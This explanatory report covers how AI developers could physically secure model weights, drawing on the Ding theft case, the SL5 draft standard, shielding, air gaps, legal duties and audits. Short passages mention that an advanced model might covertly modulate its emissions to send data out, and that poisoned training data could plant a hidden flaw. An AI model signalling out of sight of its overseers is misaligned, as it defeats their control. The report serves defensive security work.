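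An egress limit would have made no difference. If each of the 500 files had been one megabyte (an illustrative figure), sending them all at 10 megabits a second would have taken less than seven minutes. A limit that makes stealing weights slow barely delays the theft of documents. Only controls that check what is leaving and where it is going could have caught these files. Blocking uploads to personal accounts would probably have been better than logging them.

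The logs mattered later because Google had kept them. If Google had deleted its network records after 90 days, the period RAND suggests for entry logs, the search in late December would have reached back only to the end of September 2023 and missed everything Ding uploaded up to that May. A suspicious upload is also a reason to examine the employee's whole history immediately, and to suspend access until that is done. In this case, Google did the full search three weeks after the interview.

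The case against Ding is still in the courts. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. On 20 August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stand.

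On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. Mint reported a fine of $25,000, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reported $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing too (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on his start-up and four other Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry objected.

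### A second person

The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for an entry or an action. Nobody is ever alone with an open rack, and a command such as exporting a key or copying a checkpoint does not run until a second person approves it. The SL5 draft requires the rule both in the hall and at the keyboard.

Suppose 60 people are allowed to enter the data hall and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of being willing to steal. There is about a 5.8 percent chance that at least one of them is willing and about a 0.17 percent chance that at least two are. Those two would still have to find each other and work together, which is harder if pairs are assigned at random than if friends can choose the same shift.

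Independence is again the weak assumption, since a thief can recruit, bribe or threaten a colleague, or simply ask for help. The employee who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a harmless favour. People who approve dozens of requests a day will also start approving them unread. If only two of a day's 200 approval requests concern weights (invented figures), the reviewer should see those two separately, with a stated reason. The reviewer should not report to the person making the request.

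Requiring a second person takes up working time. If the hall needs 15 half-hour repairs a day, the rule adds seven and a half hours of work, about one extra full-time shift every day. It adds more expense at night, when one technician might otherwise cover the site alone. Operators can recover some of the time by letting the second person do other work nearby, within sight of the first. The expense seems justified for a room that holds complete copies of the weights, but an alarm and a camera may be enough for the pump room.

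### Vetting, and how often to repeat it

Background checks are meant to keep a likely thief off the list of 60. The SL5 draft sorts staff into five tiers by what they can reach. The lowest tier gets basic checks, while the top two also require interviews with the employee and their references. Monitoring and post-employment obligations become stricter with each tier. Only people in the highest tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and even they must go in pairs.

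People's circumstances change after they are hired, so screening has to be repeated. SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* sets the interval at 18 months for the lowest tier and 13 months for the highest, with an extra check when someone moves to a more sensitive job or monitoring reveals a concern. If an employee becomes disloyal at a random moment, the next routine check is on average nine months away under the longer interval and six and a half under the shorter one. For 60 people, the shorter interval means about 55 checks a year instead of 40.

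Ding's case shows how much can depend on when staff are screened. He started work on 13 May 2019 and, according to the indictment, made his first upload on 21 May 2022. If Google had screened him when he started and every 18 months after that, one check would have fallen eight days before the first upload and the next in November 2023, six months after the main series of uploads ended. Screening every 13 months would have put a check in August 2022, less than three months after the first upload and shortly after a Chinese company had offered him a senior job.

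That check might not have found anything. The court papers show no history of bad cheques or break-ins, and Ding hid both of his Chinese ventures from Google, so he could have lied to an interviewer who asked about outside work. The SL5 Task Force calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research and is developing two approaches. A formal partnership, in which the government investigates staff under its existing powers, would give the strongest assurance but may need new laws. A scheme that companies run themselves would be quicker to start but would give them less information about the people they clear.

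## What would it take to keep out a state?

A state that wants a company's model weights has better options than bribing a technician, such as tampering with chips before they leave the factory or renting a building across the road to pick up stray signals. It can also wait years for an opening. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025, is trying to work out how a private company could withstand such an attacker. About 100 people from AI companies, data centre operators and government take part in its technical work.

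The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the attacker to a team of 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of published research. Such a team can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, and it can use access that its state has built up over decades.

That budget is about five times the training cost RAND reported for Google's Gemini Ultra, so a state that spends it probably isn't trying to save on training. Thiergart and colleagues expect the target to be a model that can do AI research largely by itself, which would help its owner build better models. They also expect such a model to be worth more for research inside the company than for sales to customers. Much of their design depends on this assumption, because a model with outside users can't run on a network with no outside connection.

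### Starting with what takes years

The Task Force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, but leaves adoption to each company. A company that had prepared should be able to switch to SL5 within six months, so the draft starts with the protections that take longer than that to add. A chip maker can't build a protected memory region into a chip after the design has gone to the factory, and a builder can't easily wrap metal shielding around a hall full of running servers.

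The draft has 43 controls in ten families, all additions to the federal catalogue SP 800-53. Three concern physical protection, compared with eleven on systems and communications and nine on suppliers. This count understates the physical requirements, because a separate chapter covers the construction of the building. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security government baselines, which they plan to map in later versions.

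IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* supports starting early because building security in is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. Nevo is more open to converting existing sites and wants the US government to study whether public and commercial ones could reach SL5.

### Rules for classified rooms

The construction chapter borrows from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), in force since 2010. The directive and its technical standards set out how the US government builds and guards rooms for handling its most sensitive intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues keep many of the rules but adapt them for a company to apply. They replace classified information with the company's weights and secrets, government clearance with its own vetting, and the government official who approves the room with its chief security officer or site manager.

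Any machine with a network path to the protected information must be in what the draft calls a Red Zone. The zone's walls, floor and ceiling muffle speech and form a barrier with no gaps, even around pipes, ducts and cables. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and those windows don't open and are shielded against radio waves and light. Each entrance and exit has a vestibule. All equipment is wired, and technicians remove or disable any wireless parts.

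Soundproofing adds little in a hall full of loud fans, but Red Zones also include offices. A researcher in San Francisco who works on the protected network would sit in a sealed room without a phone.

The rules also require guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if staff lock the sensitive material in approved containers whenever the room is empty, and within five if the material stays accessible. Staff can't lock running servers in a safe overnight as they can documents, so the five-minute limit seems right for a data hall.

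Even five minutes may be too long. The table applies both limits to the earlier example of an intruder who needs 30 seconds for the fence, 120 for the building entrance, 90 for the cage and 60 for the rack.

| First alarm | Delay still ahead | Guards take 5 minutes | Guards take 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 300 seconds | Just in time | 10 minutes late |
| Building entrance | 270 seconds | 30 seconds late | 10.5 minutes late |
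| Cage | 150 seconds | 2.5 minutes late | 12.5 minutes late |

This site could follow the rule and still lose a drive. It needs either stronger barriers or guards who arrive well within the limit. Layers of detection outside the Red Zone, which the draft calls for, also help because they move the first alarm outwards.

### Signals that pass through walls

Computers leak information through electromagnetic, acoustic and other signals, known as emanations. Currents in chips and cables produce weak radio waves, and changes in the machine's workload show up on its power line. An attacker with a sensitive receiver nearby may be able to reconstruct some of the data. The US government's programme against this is called TEMPEST.

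Thiergart and colleagues call for radio shielding around each Red Zone and equipment that smooths its power supply. Machines that process the protected weights also need shielded racks, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels. Every 10 decibels is a factor of ten in power, so the racks reduce it by a factor of

$$10^{100/10} = 10^{10}$$

or ten billion. In open space, where radio power falls with the square of the distance, a receiver would have to move 100,000 times as far away to see the same drop.

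How much of this a site needs depends on what could leak. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a leak of 5 kilobits a second, which would take more than three years to carry the 8-bit weights of a model with 70 billion parameters. The table applies the same rate to other secrets.

| Secret | Size | Time to leak at 5 kilobits a second |
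|---|---|---|
| An encryption key | 256 bits | 0.05 seconds |
| A few pages of code | 5 kilobytes | 8 seconds |
| 8-bit weights of a trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 51 years |

A slow leak is therefore useless for stealing the weights directly, but more than fast enough for stealing the key that unlocks a stolen drive. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that tolerating slow leaks makes the defences much cheaper and quicker to install. But MIRI is considering inspectors who don't trust a data centre's owner and worry about large hidden transfers, whereas a developer also has to protect its keys from slow leaks.

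Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether the racks need the full 100 decibels. They say the choice of ICD 705 rules depends on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research ideas. They add that an advanced AI model might deliberately vary its machine's emissions to send messages out, but cite no experiment in which one has done so.

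Ordinary data centres do little to control emanations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that, outside classified settings, current standards rarely recommend adequate controls.

### An isolated network with an enclave inside

The draft's network is air-gapped, with no connection to outside networks. It contains one or more weight enclaves for the machines that work directly with the weights. Only code that has passed tests and carries a valid digital signature may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively. Researchers and AI agents can test unreviewed code elsewhere on the network, in confined environments with few privileges. They can also query the model in the enclave, and its answers are subject to the enclave's limit on outgoing data.

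The protected network can span several buildings, and the draft requires each link between them to have two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. If a state had a 5 percent chance of breaking each device (an invented figure) and the flaws were independent, it would have a 0.25 percent chance of breaking both. Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone must also run through hardened conduit with alarms, even when it is encrypted. The ordinary rules for classified rooms require such conduit only for unencrypted traffic.

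The term "air-gapped" overstates the isolation of a network that may reach from a data centre to an office in another city. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. If no one can, a developer would have to put its researchers next to the machines or do without fast connections between sites.

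The network also needs data from outside, and an attacker can hide something harmful in it. Poisoned training data, for example, might give a model a flaw that appears only later. The draft requires all incoming data to wait in a physically separate area while software screens it and people review doubtful cases. But it concedes that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, so a state could try to sabotage a model without sending anyone near the building.

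### A data centre that does less

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) instead proposes a site that only runs trained models (inference). RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access in return for SL5 protection.

*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026), a set of slides by Steve Comer of RAND and the systems engineer William Young, describes similar trade-offs. Comer and Young began with the losses the site must prevent and removed every step and feature it did not need. The usual method is to list threats and add a control for each. The last column of the table gives the likely drawback of each choice.

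| Design question | Comer and Young's choice | What users probably give up |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delays | Instant answers |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Frequent updates and web access |
| Type of design | Custom-built for one purpose | Standard equipment and new uses |
| Deliveries | Restricted physical inputs | Quick repairs and upgrades |
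| Staff | As few people on site as possible | Routine maintenance by hand |

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". This makes sense, since each extra program or cable gives an attacker something new to try, but their slides don't measure the difference.

Data enters and leaves RAND's site through one-way links called data diodes. In a typical optical diode, the sending side has a light source but no detector, and the receiving side has a detector but no light source. No software error can make data flow backwards, because the receiving side has no hardware to send it. In *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose the same principle for AI terminals that only receive data. They have applied for a patent on parts of their design, so they have a commercial interest in it.

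One-way links are awkward to use because the receiver can't report that a message has gone missing, so the sender has to add error correction or send everything several times. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of getting lost, the chance of losing all three copies of a message would be one in a million.

A site whose model answers users' questions also needs an outbound link, and weights can travel over that link as easily as answers. A data diode on the link keeps outsiders from sending commands in, but it doesn't control what leaves, so the site still needs to limit how fast data goes out and check that data.

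RAND also relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or circuit does what its specification requires for every possible input. Testing can't achieve this for anything but the simplest parts. A component with a 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second it would take

$$\frac{2^{64}}{10^9\ \text{per second}} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{seconds} \approx 585\ \text{years}$$

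to try them all. A proof covers every input at once, but only for the properties that the engineers wrote down. If they proved that a filter passes nothing but text, a thief could still encode weights as text. A proof about software also tells the operator nothing about emanations or a bribed guard.

Proofs also take a lot of work. Nevo notes that AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, and wants the US defence research agency DARPA to develop methods that organisations without specialists can use. RAND avoids much of the problem by minimising features and applying formal methods to the components that need the most assurance, including the rules for passing data between separate parts of the site.

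RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. An intelligence agency could use one to analyse a batch of documents overnight. A site like this would be a poor fit for a public chatbot, and an AI agent that has to browse the web couldn't work there. The recommendation for emergency response is surprising if the service is as intermittent as in Comer and Young's version, unless the team can wait for answers.

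If a state has already copied the weights at a less secure training site, even a perfectly secure inference site protects only users' data and the integrity of the model.

RAND says that its site "can be implemented today using proven technologies". Nevo writes that no existing facility or plan can both fully use frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. The two statements are compatible because RAND's site gives up full use of the systems. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its claim is about the component technologies, not a finished site that has withstood an attack.

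### Heat and power through a sealed wall

ICD 705 was made for rooms with desks and filing cabinets, whereas a data hall turns a huge amount of electricity into heat. Suppose a hall uses 100 megawatts and outside air carries all the heat away, warming by 15 degrees on the way through. A cubic metre of air absorbs about 1,200 joules per degree, so the hall needs

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1{,}200 \times 15} \approx 5{,}600\ \text{cubic metres of air a second}$$

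At 5 metres a second, the incoming air needs about 1,100 square metres of openings, about the area of four tennis courts, and the outgoing air needs slightly more. Metal honeycomb panels let air through while blocking radio waves, but covering that area would be expensive, and every panel needs protection from intruders.

Water cooling makes the problem much smaller. Water absorbs about 4.2 million joules per cubic metre per degree, so with a 10-degree rise the hall needs only 2.4 cubic metres a second. At a flow speed of 2 metres a second, that requires pipes with a total cross-section of 1.2 square metres. The pumps and cooling towers can stand outside the Red Zone, but they remain exposed to sabotage.

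Liquid cooling removes much of the objection that a data hall can't be sealed. The power supply is harder to secure, because the equipment that keeps signals off the power lines has to handle the load of a small town instead of an office.

A developer could also put only the machines that hold weights in a shielded enclave. This works better for inference than for training, where the weights are spread over so many machines that the enclave may fill most of the hall. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave needs its own racks, room or building, and how to separate the power, cooling and fire systems that Red Zones share. They accept that AI data centres may need an updated version of ICD 705. The draft still lacks some of the specifications a builder would need for an SL5 data centre.

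### What it would cost in research and money

The enclave's rules would slow any work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and research into how a model works internally. Suppose a researcher changes some code, runs it for an hour and uses the result to decide on the next change. If testing and signing each change takes another three hours (an invented figure), the researcher gets two results in an eight-hour day instead of eight.

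The Task Force proposes keeping as much research as possible outside the enclave, where unreviewed code can run. This helps with experiments that need only the model's answers, but not when researchers must change or inspect the weights.

In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft appeared, Thiergart (2025) said that US clearance procedures were too slow for the AI industry, that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that top engineers would refuse to move to a data centre in the desert. Many of these engineers are not US citizens, so the industry can't simply copy government practice. Thiergart wants to adapt government methods where possible and invent new ones elsewhere, but several of the new ones don't exist yet.

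Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The figure appears to cover whole data centres, including computers that a developer would buy anyway, so the extra cost of the security is smaller. Nobody has published a separate figure for that extra cost.

A company that pays for all this alone may fall behind competitors that don't. It also bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its model. For both reasons, Nevo expects companies to invest less than society needs. Thiergart suggests rewarding better security with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. The exemptions seem risky if they cover fire safety, since sealed halls already make escape harder.

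Nevo replies to the cost objection that the government should pay for the tools and pilot sites first and decide later whether anyone has to use them. This would not in itself slow down research, and it would let the country respond quickly if a model became strategically important. The argument is good for research and prototypes but weaker for full-size buildings and special chips, because most of the money for those has to be spent before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

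### Where a company needs its government

Ordinary companies cannot buy some of the best equipment. The US National Security Agency (NSA) certifies a higher grade of encryption device for the government and its contractors, and the government's trusted chip suppliers serve the same customers. Nevo adds that the United States has held back some of its technology against hardware tampering because it is sensitive. The draft's references for the TEMPEST tests and the rack shielding link to copies on unofficial websites, and the tests date from 1992, so a private builder may struggle even to find out the current requirements.

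Governments can also investigate staff more thoroughly, warn a company about a planned operation and test its defences realistically. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems using unpublished software flaws, break-ins and deception. Commercial testers can't match this, so a company that has passed only commercial tests has little evidence about how it would fare against a state.

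*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects companies to seek help from intelligence and security agencies at the top of the scale, which it places at the high end of SL4 and at SL5. Thiergart also thinks that SL5, unlike the lower levels, requires industry and government to work together. Nevo goes furthest and wants the government to own the full-scale sites and run them with private partners, as the US Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. That would solve the problem of access to secret methods but would also give one government a great deal of control over the most capable models.

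The draft would still let a company approve its own rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because a security officer who refuses approval may delay a project worth billions to the employer. Companies may also adopt the affordable parts, skip the isolation and the supplier rules, and call the result SL5. An outside inspector with the power to refuse approval would make such a claim harder.

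### Whether a determined state would still get in

The sceptics' best argument is that the defender has to close every route while the attacker needs only one. RAND listed 38 attack routes in 2024. If a state had an independent 2 percent chance on each (an invented figure), its overall chance would be

$$1 - 0.98^{38} \approx 54\ \text{percent}$$

Removing half of the 38 routes would reduce the overall chance of a theft to 32 percent. Keeping all 38 but cutting the chance of success on each to 0.2 percent would reduce it to 7 percent. RAND's simplified site is meant to do both, because a system with fewer features has fewer routes in and is easier to verify. But even 7 percent is a high risk, because the owner can never get stolen weights back.

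Some attacks avoid the building's security. Someone at a chip factory can add a hidden flaw to chips that the data centre then accepts as a legitimate delivery. Thiergart said in 2025 that there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so other controls would have to compensate. People can also reveal research ideas in conversation, and RAND considers these ideas far harder to contain than weights. Sealed rooms do not protect against a missile, or against a government that sends soldiers to a site on its own territory.

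The Task Force claims only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states, and Thiergart argues that companies can at least make an attack much more expensive. Delay also helps, because stolen weights are worth less once better models exist. An operation that takes three years instead of three months may yield a model that nobody wants any more. These arguments are convincing for theft but less so for sabotage, where a single success at the right moment could be enough.

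No public test can settle the dispute, because a company may never learn that its weights were stolen, and a state has no reason to announce that it tried to steal them and failed.

Developers are also far from being able to keep out a state. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that no company had published its level. The estimate is now well over a year old, and Thiergart leads a campaign for stronger security, but no better public figure has replaced it.

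The plan to switch to SL5 within six months has a weakness of its own, since a company remains exposed while it switches. If a state had a 3 percent chance of stealing the weights in each of those months (another invented figure), it would succeed with probability

$$1 - 0.97^{6} \approx 17\ \text{percent}$$

before the new protection was complete. Checkpoints from the training run are exposed even earlier. To protect a particular model from a state, a company would have to make the switch before it starts training that model.

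## What must AI companies do today, and what can outsiders check?

The laws that deal with model weights require companies to protect them adequately or to publish how they do so. None of these laws specifies a fence, a type of entry reader or a response time. Voluntary standards are more detailed, but companies may ignore them. A company's own promises are binding only where a law or contract makes them so.

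### Duties in law

| Rule | Date | Duty towards weights | Does it reach the building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since 2 August 2025 | Ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Yes, in general terms |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Published 10 July 2025 | Set a security goal, keep a register of copies, encrypt them and limit access | Yes, with specific measures |
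| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers cybersecurity for unreleased weights | Only by implication |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | Probably only by implication |

The EU duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses such a risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

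"Adequate" is vague, so the code of practice is more useful to someone designing an entrance. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They must aim to protect against at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. The code calls for them to limit physical access to data centres to staff who need it and to inspect regularly for unauthorised people or devices, though it doesn't define "regular". These measures are similar to the physical ones in RAND's SL3. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aim.

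METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used the code's safety and security chapter to write an example framework for an imaginary developer, with placeholders to fill in. This should help companies that are new to writing frameworks, but it also makes a well-written framework weak evidence that a company's buildings are secure.

SB 53 covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their frameworks must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Stealing a drive that holds the weights is an unauthorised transfer, so a framework that ignored physical entry would be hard to defend, but the law doesn't require companies to describe their entry controls. A company may also redact passages to protect its security if it describes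 the kind of material it removed and keeps the full text for five years.

The company must follow the framework it publishes and may not make materially false statements about doing so. So if it promises that nobody will ever be alone in the data hall, California's attorney general can enforce that promise. But this gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep every promise vague. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at about half a percent of what RAND reported Google had spent on training Gemini Ultra.

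Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. Theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury, so a company need not report a theft if the thief has not yet used the model. This is a serious gap because it helps keep the rate of such thefts unknown.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required physical as well as technical protections. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act close to SB 53, although New York's law requires incident reports within 72 hours.

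US federal law mostly regulates data centres for purposes other than protecting model weights. WilmerHale lists reviews of foreign investment, the Justice Department's data security programme and export controls among the requirements that site developers should consider. These rules affect who may invest in a site, see sensitive data or obtain advanced chips, but they don't set a standard for guarding weights.

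### What a certificate establishes about a building

Data centre operators often respond to questions about security with an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. Both involve an outside auditor and are worth having, but they cover less than buyers tend to assume.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company seeking certification chooses which sites and systems to cover, assesses the risks to them and selects controls. The standard's annex lists 93 controls, 14 of them physical, such as secure perimeters and entry checks. The company may leave some out if it explains why. An auditor checks that the company manages security as it has described, returns each year, and reassesses the whole system after three years.

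A certificate that covers a data hall shows that somebody is responsible for its doors and reviews the risks, but not how strong the doors are. One certified hall may have an entry vestibule with three-factor authentication, while another may have a keypad with a shared code, if its owner judged the risk acceptable.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accounting firm assesses a service company against criteria that include control of physical access. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Type 2 is much better evidence about a door's security, because staff can more easily prepare an entrance for one day than keep it in order for months. A Type 2 report also describes the auditor's tests and any failures, but companies usually show it only to customers who agree to keep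 it confidential.

A developer's SOC 2 report may also leave out the building where the weights are. If the developer rents its machines, it may exclude the landlord's controls, and the report then covers only the developer's side, such as its accounts and offices. Customers also need the landlord's report, and need to check that it includes the building's address.

Auditors generally check samples. Suppose that 4 percent of former employees still have a working card (an invented figure), and the auditor checks 25 of them. The chance of finding none of the working cards is

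$$0.96^{25} \approx 36\ \text{percent}$$

Even a thorough sample only tests whether the company follows its procedure. Neither audit normally tests whether an impostor could get in by using an artificial finger or by telling the guard that he has cut his thumb.

Much audit work concerns documents. In its guidelines for auditing model providers, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells auditors to check a provider's own audit policies by confirming that they exist, finding management's formal approval, and looking for records of staff training. These checks are reasonable for that purpose, but a company can pass them all even if the reader at its entrance is badly wired.

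### Standards made for other buildings

The most systematic comparison of existing standards with AI sites is a gap analysis that the Foundation for American Innovation published in February 2026. It applied widely used standards, including ISO 27001, SOC 2 and several from NIST, to a single-owner data centre dedicated to training frontier models. Its main finding is that none of these standards was designed for AI training.

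The foundation considers many of the standards' controls essential, but objects that the standards don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets. In an ordinary data centre, an auditor may see a checkpoint as a recovery file that needs a backup, but at an AI site the same file is a portable copy of the model.

Some standard security techniques are also poorly suited to AI data centres. Companies usually inspect traffic where it enters or leaves a network, but training sends enormous amounts of data between machines inside the network, where there may be no place to inspect it. Responding to an alarm is also harder, because stopping the machines wastes expensive computing time. The foundation concludes that developers either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls, which outsiders have no consistent way to assess.

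This finding is about documents, so it doesn't show that any particular site is insecure. A developer can do more than a standard requires, but outsiders can't tell from a certificate whether it has.

The foundation suggests adapting a proven standard instead of starting again, beginning with the high-impact baseline in NIST's catalogue, the set of controls meant for systems whose failure would do severe harm. In an outline of additional controls for predictive AI systems, NIST (2026) assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline, and invites comments on that assumption. Of the two, only the high baseline requires a separate check on physical access to the system itself, in addition to the check at the building's entrance. That makes it the better starting point for a hall with complete copies of the weights.

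### Standards that are still in progress

*Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found no separate effort to set cybersecurity requirements for AI data centres, and proposed a framework with six layers, one of them physical access. Several such efforts now exist, but the official American one has so far not covered the building itself.

NIST published SP 800-239, its draft on AI data centre security, on 27 July 2026. Guo and Tomlinson compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a set of security controls, and look for threats that those controls may not cover. Their recommendations deal with how users reach the machines, and how the machines compute, store data and receive instructions. The draft leaves the site, its power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to separate work. It discusses threats from suppliers and insiders,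 but an operator could follow all its recommendations without changing the factory password on the front-door lock.

Private companies may use the draft or ignore it. In Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley warns that this may not last, because NIST's publications often end up in government contracts. Such contracts already require contractors to follow SP 800-53. Wiley also notes that the draft emphasises the duties of data centre operators more than those of tenants and model owners. That makes sense for locks and servers, but a developer that rents space still decides how many copies of its weights exist and who may read them.

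The comment period for Guo and Tomlinson's draft closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. At a NIST workshop on 22 and 23 July, Tomlinson presented a framework for AI data centre security from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center does not appear to have published that framework by early December either.

The workshop's programme included sessions on construction, power, cooling and physical security, and a talk from the SL5 Task Force on adapting the rules for classified rooms. The titles show that people are working on the design and physical security of data centres, but not what requirements may follow, or when.

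The Center now appears to be called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Under that name, it has worked with two other US agencies on ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. These practices concern AI agents that act outside their instructions, so they have little to do with physical security. NIST also intends to update its general guidance on responding to incidents and to study what logs and evidence investigators need when AI systems are involved, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. This plan may be more useful for physical security. It could include the response plans for stolen weights and altered checkpoints that the Foundation for American Innovation had asked for.

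RAND's own standard, *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), is further along. Published on 25 August, it sets out 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, to address 31 attack routes that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to twelve months, or roughly five to ten a week.

That is a demanding pace for anything that involves building work. The standard does give auditors a list to check, whereas RAND's 2024 benchmark was never meant as a compliance scheme. But the standard has no legal force and, unlike the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, doesn't aim to keep out state attackers.

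### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

A company may write that fingerprint readers protect its data halls, which is a stated measure. An independent firm may confirm that every hall had a working reader for six months, which is an outside audit. If testers then try to get past the readers 30 times and the company reports how often they succeeded, outsiders have a test result. Only the test shows how hard it is to get in. If all 30 attempts were independent and failed, a reader of the results could be 95 percent confident that the true success rate was below

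$$1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\ \text{percent}$$

Nearly everything that the three companies have published about protecting weights consists of stated measures.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its AI Safety Level 3 protections as more than 100 security controls. They included limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access to weights, and restrictions on which programs staff computers may run. The controls were aimed at criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, and Anthropic did not claim they would stop the most sophisticated attackers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time listed physical security, encryption, monitoring and minimising access to the weights among the ways to build a security perimeter. The policy didn't describe the doors or the guards, and Anthropic has since rewritten it.

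OpenAI has written more about building security, but mostly about what the industry will need. In a May 2024 essay on secure infrastructure, it expected AI data centres to have fortifications, round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules and bans on carrying data-bearing devices in or out. It didn't claim that its own sites already had all of these. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 calls for regular outside audits, which would be more useful if the public could see their scope and findings.

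The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels, which makes its goals easier to compare than those of the other two companies. It recommends protection in line with SL2 for models that could give significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. The framework presents these levels as recommendations for the whole industry, and recommending a level doesn't show that any site has reached it.

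Google also publicly describes the physical security at its data centres, including vehicle barriers, metal detectors, cameras, biometric identification and laser-based intrusion detection. It can do so partly because it owns many of the buildings it uses. OpenAI and Anthropic have relied heavily on other companies' data centres, so evidence about door security may have to come from those companies.

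None of the three appears to have published results from a break-in test at a site that holds weights. They may well have run such tests, and there are good reasons to keep the results private.

### How much secrecy is justified

An intruder who knows the make of a fingerprint reader can buy one and practise on it. If he knows that the guards need 240 seconds to reach the rack, he can plan to be gone in 200. Cryptographers deal with this problem by publishing the design of a system and keeping only the key secret, because a key is easy to replace. A data centre can't do the same, because after a leak the operator can change codes and patrol times, but not the thickness of a wall or the distance to the guard post.

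But secrecy also hides negligence, because outsiders can't tell whether a company's hidden defences are good. A similar dispute arose over the White House's decision not to publish details of its framework for assessing the cybersecurity risks of new AI models. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* summarises the critics' point that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The article replies that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe, and that governments may want to keep knowledge about offensive capabilities private.

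That reply is weaker for buildings, because people have been testing locks and guards for a long time. A company can make the test method public without revealing the floor plan. It could also publish the date of a test, who carried it out, how many attempts they made, how many succeeded and whether it has fixed the faults. It could wait until the repairs were finished and leave out the location. A customer or regulator would learn much more from this than from a certificate, and it would be of very little use to a thief.

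### Ways to check without publishing the plans

The obvious solution is to let an inspector see everything and publish only the conclusions. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed experts and examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketched four approaches for AI. The ratings in the table are their own judgements.

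| Approach | Main outside checks | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
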